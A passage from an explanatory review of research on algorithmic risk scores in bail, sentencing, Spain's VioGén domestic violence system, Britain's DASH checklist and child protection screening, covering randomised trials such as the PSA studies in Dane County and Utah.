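Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to cite if the person reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in American political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They could not test whether the shorter sentences led to more sexual violence, because most of the people who received them were still in prison during the study period.

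*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the risk forecast behind it. Bail judges in Kentucky could already see whether a tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk for missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, the state began to recommend that judges set no cash bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The forecasts did not change, so if judges cared only about the information in them, the recommendation should have made no difference.

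For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions, meaning those without cash bail, by 30% to 40%. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To separate the two effects, Albright adjusted the result using an estimate that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80% of cases. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see without a tool that such people are low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

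Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The evidence for this is indirect. It makes it unlikely that judges were responding to new information, but they might also have followed the recommendation because it showed what the state wanted, or because following it was easiest.

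Judges' behaviour around elections fits fairly well with the idea that they follow scores to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, so the temporary shift seems to have benefited the judges more than the public.

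In Kentucky, judges' decisions changed considerably once the same forecast came with a recommendation, so a court that adopts an advisory score also has to decide whether to attach one. Some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and in another version of the paper Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

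### Too much deference or too little?

Pooled results suggest that introducing a risk tool changes less than either its supporters or its critics expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and others combined 22 observational studies. After agencies adopted a tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. The reviewers call both reductions small, but the reduction in incarceration would not be small if it were real, since a court that had been incarcerating 50% of defendants would now incarcerate about 39%. The reduction in reoffending would lower a rate of 20% to about 17.5%.

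The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem than the size of the effects. Viljoen's team judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Governments often introduce several reforms at once, as Kentucky did in 2011, so researchers who compare outcomes before and after a tool's introduction can easily attribute the effects of other reforms to the tool. In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Lawson and others found little evidence that tools had widened racial or ethnic differences, but they also found few high-quality studies.

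Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions. The first randomised trial of the PSA also supports this view. They see no sign that judges rely on scores too much, and cite the declining influence of the risk score used in Virginia. Laboratory experiments had similar results. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and others, people changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's forecast. In another, by Green and Chen, an algorithm's advice made people more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it.

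Judges can, however, reject a tool's recommendation in many cases and still give it too much weight in others. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. But their release rate dropped by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although people just on either side of that line posed nearly the same risk.

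All these studies compare averages over hundreds or thousands of cases. To detect harmful deference, researchers would have to find cases in which a judge had good evidence that the score was wrong and followed it anyway. Such cases may be too rare to affect an average. A judge could defer too little to the score in most cases and still defer too much in a case like Marsh's, where the file has a reassuring score on the cover sheet and a letter further down.

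## Randomised experiments with risk scores

The studies in the last section had to infer how a score affected judges' decisions. In an experiment, researchers can measure the effect directly by randomly choosing which cases include the score. They have done this with volunteers reading case summaries and, in Wisconsin and Utah, with judges deciding real cases.

### Volunteers who see a score

People usually adjust their forecasts towards a score when they see one, but not all the way. In the 2019 experiments described earlier, Grgić-Hlača's participants seldom changed their forecasts, and Green and Chen's participants would have done better by copying the algorithm. Both experiments recruited members of the public online, so they don't show how professionals would respond.

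*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) tested both groups. Participants forecast violent reoffending by people released from prison in Catalonia. Each participant read 23 facts about each of eleven people, whose details the researchers had blended from similar real cases to protect privacy. A control group made one forecast per case. The other participants made a forecast, saw an algorithm's forecast based on Catalonia's own prison tool, and could then revise theirs.

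Members of the public revised about 26% of their forecasts. The 29 participants with a background in criminology, psychology or social work, most of them professionals, revised 37%, and the 25 data scientists revised 13%. The table gives the AUCs for members of the public in the second round of the study.

| | First forecast | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the score | 0.65 | |
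| Saw it as a probability | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Saw it as a rank among prisoners | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.75 | |

Participants who saw a probability improved by 0.09, but they ended only 0.02 above the control group, which had no help. Portela and colleagues suggest that participants who knew advice was coming put less effort into their first forecasts. The control group had only 17 people, so its 0.65 is uncertain. If this explanation is right, judges asked to record their own view before they see a score may form that view carelessly.

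Even the best of these groups did worse than the algorithm alone. Without the score, the professionals and data scientists were more accurate than the public by 0.02 to 0.09, and seeing the score improved their forecasts by 0.01 to 0.09. Few of the differences between people with and without the score were statistically significant.

Eleven cases are also too few to show how accurate anyone is in general. In the first round, the algorithm's AUC on the chosen cases was only 0.61, and people who saw its forecasts did about as well. The researchers then replaced two cases, which raised the algorithm's AUC to 0.75.

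In group discussions, some of the professionals said that when they used the real tool at work, they sometimes "compensated" for a high rating on one item with a low rating on another, so that the final score matched their own opinion of the prisoner. A court would take such a score as an independent check on the professional's judgement, when it mostly repeated that judgement. The psychologists worried that judges might discard their reports in favour of the score.

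### The Dane County trial

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the study as the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

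In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge therefore had private information with or without the PSA. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and in 24.5% when the judge did, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

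More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the decisions they replace. To test whether they were, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for somebody who then missed a hearing or was arrested again, and cash bail for somebody who would have done neither without it. They counted these mistakes separately for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests.

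The selective labels problem hides the second kind of mistake, but random assignment gets round it, as the trial's figures for violent arrests illustrate.

| Outcome after a signature bond | Without the PSA, per 1,000 cases | With the PSA, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for violence | 38 | 46 |
| Not arrested for violence | 709 | 697 |

Because cases were randomly assigned to have the PSA or not, both groups should include about the same number of people who would avoid a violent arrest if they received a signature bond. With the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 12 fewer of these people per 1,000 cases. Those 12 must have received cash bail instead, so needless cash bail rose by 12, although nobody knows how many such cases there were in total. Missed violence rose by eight, making 20 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, a difference well within the range of chance.

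The analysis detected no change in the judge's accuracy on any of the three outcomes, but it could easily have missed a modest effect on violence. Police arrested 49 of the 943 defendants without the PSA for a new violent offence, and 60 of the 948 with it. These figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the rate of these arrests to a rise of more than half.

The same judge decided the cases with the PSA and those without it. If reading the PSA in half the cases taught the judge to assess risk in a similar way in the rest, the trial would understate the PSA's influence.

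### How the PSA would have done alone

No defendant's bail depended on the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate a range of possible results. The uncertainty comes from defendants for whom the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail. The ends of the range come from the most and least favourable assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved without cash bail.

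Even with this allowance, following the PSA every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the unaided judge imposed it on 25%. The PSA did not clearly make up for this by missing fewer people who went on to misbehave. For violent arrests, it made significantly more mistakes overall than the judge.

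That result depends on how much weight each type of mistake is given. Fewer than 6% of defendants had a violent arrest, so nearly all extra cash bail was unnecessary by this measure, and a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would probably have done better than both the judge and the PSA. Treating the two types of mistake as equally bad therefore favours the more lenient approach.

The researchers repeated the comparison with different weights. The judge did better than the PSA as long as a missed violent arrest was counted as less than about three times as bad as needless cash bail. Above that, the data could not show which was better. Many people would put the figure well above three, so the trial is weaker evidence against the PSA on violence than the main result suggests. But the PSA was not clearly better than the judge at any of the weights they tried.

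They also looked for types of cases in which the judge should follow the PSA. They found only those in which the defendant had fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests, and was also flagged for violence. Showing the PSA only in such cases would have cut mistakes about new arrests by one percentage point. This gives little support to a binding score, even one that binds only for the riskiest defendants.

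The study also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the PSA's inputs but not the police officer's account. The model recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Newer models might do better, especially if given the whole file.

### Why judges can win in one study and lose in another

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city described in the last section did worse than their tool, whereas the judge in Dane County did better than the PSA. Both findings can be right, largely because the two studies treated the cut-off differently.

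Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released. A judge imposes cash bail on 250 defendants, including 40 of the 100. A tool ranks defendants by risk slightly better than the judge, so its 250 highest scorers include 50 of the 100. But the local table recommends cash bail for the 360 highest scorers, including 65 of the 100.

| | Cash bail | Missed arrests | Needless cash bail | All mistakes |
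|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 60 | 210 | 270 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Tool, with the local table | 360 | 35 | 295 | 330 |

Angelova and her colleagues compared judges with the tool at each judge's own release rate, as in the second row, so a harsh cut-off could not count against the tool. The Dane County analysis used the recommendation as it stood, as in the third row, so the PSA could do worse because of the county's table even if its scores ranked people well. A county that wanted to make the PSA binding could change the table first.

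The judges and tools also differed. Dane County's judge may have resembled the minority of city judges who did better than their tool. The city's tool may also have ranked its defendants more accurately than the PSA ranked Dane County's.

### What happened to the defendants

The trial's organisers later analysed all the cases. In their final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) conclude that the PSA moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

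These changes had no detectable effect on new arrests, violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The rate of new arrests was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA did not sort defendants well, since those with high scores for missing hearings missed only slightly more than those with low scores. The other is that bail changed little. They estimate that the judge's choice of bail could deter only about 5% of defendants, while the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. If so, judges could not have prevented much crime through bail decisions, even with a perfect forecast.

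The second explanation also limits what the trial shows about other uses of scores. A parole board that keeps a man in prison prevents him from attacking anyone outside it, so a better forecast could make more difference in parole cases.

### Utah and triage scores

A larger trial in four Utah counties tested the PSA in courts where judges were much harsher than it recommended. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests from the trial in their 2026 paper on triage scores. Utah judges made the first bail decision from an online file, without a hearing, so a defendant's demeanour could not influence them. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the police and any criminal history they looked up.

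The table compares the two trials. "Harsher" means the judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended release without it, and "more lenient" means the opposite.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

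Showing judges the PSA's recommendations raised agreement with them by about six percentage points in both places, although the courts started from opposite positions. Utah's judges still rejected most of the recommendations. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, they ordered it 28% of the time if they could see the recommendation and 20% if they could not.

Overall, the PSA reduced the use of cash bail in Utah from about 82% of cases to 76%. The published figures imply that about 16% of defendants without the PSA and 17% with it were arrested or cited again within two years. Chance could easily explain that gap, but the figures do not rule out a rise of about two percentage points. They count arrests and citations for any offence that can carry jail time, not only violent offences.

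Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing, and whose judges had not seen that recommendation, 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail were arrested or cited again, compared with 9.8% of those who did not. Judges may have picked out the riskier people from the police account, which the PSA does not use. Cash bail may also have made some people more likely to offend, for instance by keeping them in jail until they lost their jobs.

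A risk score cannot separate these explanations, but a triage score would also estimate the effect of cash bail. Imai and colleagues distinguish four types of defendant. Suppose the PSA leads judges to release 50 people who would otherwise have faced cash bail, and these people fall into the four types as follows.

| Type | Arrested if released | Arrested with cash bail | People |
|---|---|---|---|
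| Safe | No | No | 40 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 5 |
| "Hopeless" | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 |

Suppose also that imposing cash bail on someone does 15% as much harm as a new offence. Releasing these 50 people then avoids harm equal to 7.5 offences (50 × 0.15). Bail would have stopped only five offences, so the PSA did more good than harm. The court could reach the opposite conclusion from a risk score, which predicts how many people will be arrested if released, in this case ten. If the court assumes that bail would have stopped all ten, the PSA seems to have made matters worse, because 10 is more than 7.5.

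Suppose a second court thinks cash bail does only 5% as much harm as a new offence. Releasing the 50 people then avoids harm equal to 2.5 offences, less than the five offences that bail would have prevented. This court should conclude that its judges did better without the PSA. The two courts can therefore rank the aided and unaided judges differently even if they agree on every fact about the defendants.

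In the Utah data, the more harm Imai and colleagues attached to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. This makes sense because the PSA led judges to impose cash bail less often. They also allowed for regret, an extra penalty for imposing bail on somebody who would have behaved anyway. With some combinations of values, the data did not clearly favour either the aided or the unaided judges.

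Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, so the researchers estimated averages by comparing similar defendants who did and did not face cash bail. The comparison is fair only if the researchers know every relevant fact that influenced the judge. That assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the judges worked from files that the researchers also obtained, including the text of the police accounts.

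The paper uses triage scores to evaluate decisions and does not provide an instrument that a court could adopt. Building one would be harder than building a risk score. The makers of the VRAG needed only to know who was violent after release, whereas the makers of a triage score would also need good evidence about how bail, treatment or supervision affects different people, and would have to decide how bad each mistake is before anyone could use the score to recommend a decision.

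### Does assessing risk prevent violence?

None of these trials tested structured professional judgement, whose supporters say its main purpose is to prevent violence. Two trials in psychiatric services come closer to testing whether it does, and their results conflict.

In 2008 Abderhalden and colleagues published a trial conducted in Swiss acute psychiatric wards. Nurses on randomly chosen wards used a short checklist of warning signs, such as irritability and threats, to assess newly admitted patients. When a patient's risk was high, staff had to consider how to prevent violence. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% relative to the other wards, after adjustment, and coercive measures fell by 27%.

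Troquete and colleagues (2013) tested the START, a structured guide to a person's strengths and vulnerabilities, combined with shared care planning in Dutch outpatient forensic psychiatry. Case managers in one group used the guide and planned care with their clients. The share of clients with a violent or criminal incident fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. About a third of the clients who should have received the assessment never did.

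The settings may explain the different results. Nurses see patients all day and can act within minutes when someone becomes agitated, while a case manager may not see a client for weeks. The Swiss trial also required staff to consider precautions for high-risk patients, so its benefit may have come as much from the precautions as from the forecasts. The trial randomised a small number of whole wards, so a few unusual ones could have greatly affected the result.

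Neither trial compared structured judgement with an actuarial score. The Swiss checklist produces a score, so its success does not show that a professional's overall rating works better than adding up the items. A court also resembles the Dutch service more than the Swiss wards, because a judge usually makes one decision and sees little of the person afterwards.

### Professionals who never look at the score

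A tool can also fail because people do not use it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave American public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive, rather than violence or reoffending. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software's predictions were more accurate than theirs. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

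Interviews suggested several reasons. The lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help much. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they knew about the client, even though it was more accurate without those facts. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also made some lawyers trust it less.

These lawyers' distrust resembles Meehl's broken-leg argument for overriding a prediction in the rare case with a decisive fact, but they distrusted the tool as a whole.

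*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's risk tool for sentencing. It argues that such tools take a lot of resources and have not shown benefits in practice. In Dane County and Utah, by contrast, judges received the PSA with the case papers and did not have to look for it, which may be one reason it influenced at least some of their decisions.

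## Risk scores in domestic violence and child protection

At a bail hearing, a defendant can lose his freedom because of a high score. When a woman reports her husband to the police, the score also measures the danger he poses, but officers use it to decide how much protection to give her. They have hours to decide, and the mistake they fear most is leaving a victim unprotected. A low score can directly harm her, because officers may withhold help she has asked for.

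Protection is therefore often worth giving even when the risk is low. If missing an attack is 19 times as bad as checking on a woman who would have been safe, the action threshold is a 5% risk of attack (1 ÷ 20). But officers guarding one woman cannot guard another at the same time, and a needless child protection investigation can frighten a family.

### How Spain's VioGén works

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) counts more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that police were monitoring 101,962 cases in 2024, 22% more than a year earlier.

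The officer handling the complaint completes a form about the man, the woman, any children, and past and present violence. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, describes a version with 35 indicators, each of which the officer marks yes, no or not known. The woman is not allowed to fill in the form herself, and the officer should check her account against witnesses and other sources. A fixed formula, which does not learn from new cases, then gives a risk level. Officers must finish the assessment before she leaves the police station, but they have up to 72 hours to correct the form before the file goes to court.

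Each level adds compulsory police measures to those for the levels below it. The table gives the main measures under the 2025 rules and how soon police must reassess the case if nothing happens.

| Level | Main measures | Reassess within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Round-the-clock contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days, or 90 without a court order |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional checks at her home, work and children's school | 30 days |
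| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Constant police guard for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

An officer who sees signs of danger that the form does not cover may raise the level but not lower it, so the score is binding as a minimum and advisory above it. Eticas found that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases, which is relevant to whether European law would treat the rating as an automated decision.

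The judge receives a report listing every indicator, the officer's answers and the resulting risk level. The system can add a warning that the case may be lethal, that children may be in danger, or that the man has a record of violence against other women. The first two warnings come with a recommendation for further assessment by the court. After the first report, police send the judge a new result only if the risk level has risen, so a judge who receives no new result cannot tell whether the level has fallen or stayed the same.

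The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), a manual for officers, warns that a rating never proves the facts a woman has reported. A low rating does not disprove them either. *Risk Assessment in Victims of Gender Violence* (Galera, Hernández-Romero and colleagues, 2023) examines cases in which forensic experts disagreed with the police.

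### Accuracy, and killings after low ratings

*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) tested an earlier version of the form on 7,147 new complaints. Over 320 days, police recorded further violence in 14.3% of cases. The AUC was 0.62, well below the average of about 0.72 for tools that forecast violent offending. The form flagged 79% of the cases with further violence and cleared 35% of the cases without it. For every 1,000 complaints, it would therefore flag about 113 of the 143 cases with further violence and miss about 30, while also flagging about 557 of the 857 cases without it.

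| | Further violence recorded | None recorded | Total | Share with further violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 557 | 670 | 17% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 300 | 330 | 9% |

The form missed few of the cases that led to further violence because it flagged two-thirds of all complaints. Among those it did not flag, one woman in eleven still reported more violence, so a low rating was weak grounds for refusing a woman help. Successful police protection may have made the form look less accurate than it was. Further violence that women never reported to the police would also distort the figures, in ways that are harder to predict.

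More than half of the recorded violence came within three months. Under the 2025 rules, police can wait nearly that long before reassessing a woman with a low risk rating and no court order.

The journalist Michele Catanzaro describes a psychologist who went to the police in February 2018 to report threats from her husband. She said he had broken their younger child's buggy and slapped the older child. The officer entered her answers, and VioGén rated the risk as low. A judge then refused the protection she asked for, and seven months later her husband killed both children. The form concerned violence against her, so the low rating was poor evidence that the children were safe. VioGén addresses this gap with a separate warning about children.

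According to the Australian broadcaster ABC News, Eticas counted 71 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a rating of medium or below. ABC gives the period as 2003 to 2021, though VioGén began only in 2007. The count alone is not enough to judge how well the system works, because most women receive the lower ratings and very few are killed.

The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that men had killed 247 of the roughly 814,000 women assessed with VioGén, or about 30 in every 100,000. Suppose a much better tool gave a high rating to 10,000 of every 100,000 women, including 24 of the 30 who would be killed. The other six would still die after a lower rating, and only about one in 400 of the women with a high rating would be killed. Prediction by questionnaire could not prevent all such deaths, so the protection given to women with low ratings matters a great deal.

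Some of the deaths followed clear warnings, however. Stefany González Escarramán went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The *New York Times* reported that a judge cited this rating, and her husband's lack of a criminal record, when refusing a restraining order. About a month later he stabbed her to death. In 2020 a Spanish court held the state liable for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her. Under the ruling, the authorities cannot excuse a failure to protect someone by pointing to the score, but the case does not establish how often the formula is wrong.

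Eticas audited VioGén from outside, without access to its data. More than 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems with the system. Eticas also criticised the assumption that a woman who has just suffered violence can clearly understand and answer questions on 35 indicators. This objection is serious because the formula can only use what the officer records. But interviews with a group of women cannot show how common these problems are or how much they affect accuracy.

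The audit also found that most studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop it. Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told ABC News that the engineers had never had data on what happened to women after a rating. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, which followed thousands of complaints for most of a year. Even if she is wrong, the developers' role in most of the research is a reason for independent evaluation.

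The 2025 revision removed the lowest of the old levels, "unappreciated" risk. The ministry acknowledged that the label was misleading, because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Cases at that level now count as low risk. This guarantees the women some attention and avoids telling them that police see no risk, but renaming a level does not make the forecast more accurate. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's (2025) statistics for October 2025 use the four new levels, but a count of cases at each level cannot show whether the revision works. Researchers would have to follow women at each level to find out, as they did for the earlier form.

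### Britain's DASH checklist

Police in England and Wales have mostly relied on structured professional judgement. Under a scheme called DASH, the officer asks the victim 27 questions about things like threats, stalking and strangulation, then grades the risk as standard, medium or high.

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) studied officers' risk grades in a large English police force. They found that the grades identified future victims poorly and that most answers to the risk questionnaire were only weakly related to further abuse. Grogger and colleagues (2021) compared the grades with statistical models on the same cases. The officers were less accurate than a rule that predicted no further violence for anyone, though this is a harsh comparison because such a rule protects nobody.

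A model using the DASH answers did better than the officers when missing a victim was counted as worse than a false alarm. A model using two years of criminal records did better still, and adding the DASH answers improved it very little. Grogger and colleagues suggested using criminal records to decide which calls to deal with first, then a more sensitive questionnaire to separate real dangers from false alarms.

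These results do not mean that structured judgement generally fails. Police officers often ask the DASH questions at the scene, shortly after an assault and sometimes with the suspect nearby, whereas an HCR-20 assessor has time to read the files and explain why the person has been violent. But a police force has to judge a method by how its own officers use it, and in this setting the records were more useful than the officers' risk grades.

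The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police in England and Wales, has since developed a shorter form called DARA for the first officers on the scene. It focuses more on controlling behaviour and records how often each behaviour happens, not just whether it has ever happened. Officers still decide the grade, so better questions will help only if officers judge the answers well.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

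Child protection agencies use scores at an earlier stage, to decide which reports to investigate. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. The county's publication *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that staff had previously declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

The tool combines county records into a score from 1 to 20. It mainly predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years, which is not the same as violence. State law requires an investigation of every report that meets its definition of abuse, so the tool mostly affects decisions about neglect.

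The highest scores trigger a default to investigate. In the first version, a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), there is now also a default against investigating when scores are low. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

A technical fault sometimes made the first version of the tool show the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. After the investigations, caseworkers offered services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This suggests the workers had recognised real need.

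They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the range. Overall, they investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those it marked by mistake.

The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still held the correct facts when the tool was miscounting them. A working score would have used much of the same information. The episode is therefore good evidence for keeping people who can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a score that is working properly. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Workers who have always had a score might be less likely to notice a wrong one.

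### Race and the comparison that matters

Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported that Allegheny's workers reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced by itself. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with better data from the county. Investigating every child with a high score would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

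Part of the difference arises because the hypothetical tool in the comparison would have had 58% of all children investigated, far more than the workers investigated. A different cut-off would change the gap. With the new data, the tool also went from seeming 4.5 points more accurate than the workers to seeming 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither was clearly better.

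Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the county never intended the tool to work alone. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Workers had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children, and the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. The changes came mainly from high-scoring reports, where the default applied.

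Two of the three authors helped design the tool, so independent confirmation would be valuable, but their findings are compatible with those of Cheng's team. Workers using the tool can treat Black and white families more equally than either the workers or the tool would alone.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child from home. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

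Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result just met the threshold (*p* = 0.046). Hospital records are a useful check because, unlike removals, they are not the agency's own decisions. But they also include accidents and illness, and admissions with a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change.

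The workers achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children the teams chose not to investigate also had fewer of these hospital visits afterwards.

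The tool used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, but nothing from the current report. The team knew who had called, what the caller had seen and whether something had changed at home. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably get a low score, but state law required an investigation. A child with a long history could score 20 even when the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

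When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and what was new or had happened before. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. In probation, by contrast, officers' reasons for overriding a score often repeated facts it already included.

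No team had to follow the score, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, children would have done no better than they did with workers who were free to depart from the score, though the difference could have been due to chance. Following the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

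A narrower rule, requiring an investigation for every child who scored 20, might have helped before workers could see the score. At that time, children with that score whose cases workers did not investigate went on to have far more hospital visits for harm than average. Once workers could see the score, the children with a 20 whose cases they did not investigate had close to the average number of these visits, so the rule would have added little benefit.

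### Should officers be able to lower a rating?

Spain's one-way rule guarantees a woman at least the protection that goes with her VioGén score. Louisiana's rule does the opposite, since a bad score rules out parole and a good one guarantees only a hearing. Because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than a missed attack, it makes sense to demand less evidence for raising a rating than for lowering it. Reasons to raise a rating also tend to be facts an officer can record, such as a death threat or a gun, while a reason to lower it, such as a belief that the woman is exaggerating, is usually just an impression.

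The rule also allows some flexibility. When police reassess a case, the rating can fall, but only if the formula gives a lower level on the new answers. Police can also suspend protection at any level for listed reasons, such as the man's death, imprisonment or departure from the country, which are close to Meehl's broken-leg cases.

An officer who is banned from lowering a rating can still get a lower one by answering the questions differently. In *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), American pretrial officers said they sometimes changed a tool's inputs to change its result. A ban therefore needs occasional checks of the forms against the evidence.

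The main danger of a one-way rule is that officers will place too many women at the higher levels. Suppose police have enough patrols for 100 women, 24 of whom would otherwise be attacked, and the patrols prevent half of those attacks. Officers then raise another 50 women to the same level, six of whom would otherwise be attacked. With no extra staff, each woman gets two-thirds as much protection. If the patrols then prevent only a third of the 30 attacks, they prevent ten, down from twelve.

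In this example, moving the extra women up to the higher risk level does good only if more than 24% of them would be attacked, which is the rate among women already at that level. If the police have spare patrols, a much lower rate would justify the move. Spain's rules require officers to tell their superiors when they can't provide the protection a case needs, but this helps only if the superiors can find more staff.

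A raised rating also affects the man, who may not have been convicted of anything. At the high level, police watch his movements and ask prosecutors to have him tracked. A judge deciding whether to restrict him should see the automatic level, the officer's change to it and the reason for that change. Otherwise the judge may mistake a rating raised as a precaution for a prediction of violence. Recording both levels would also let researchers check whether women whose ratings officers raised were attacked more often than other women with the same score.

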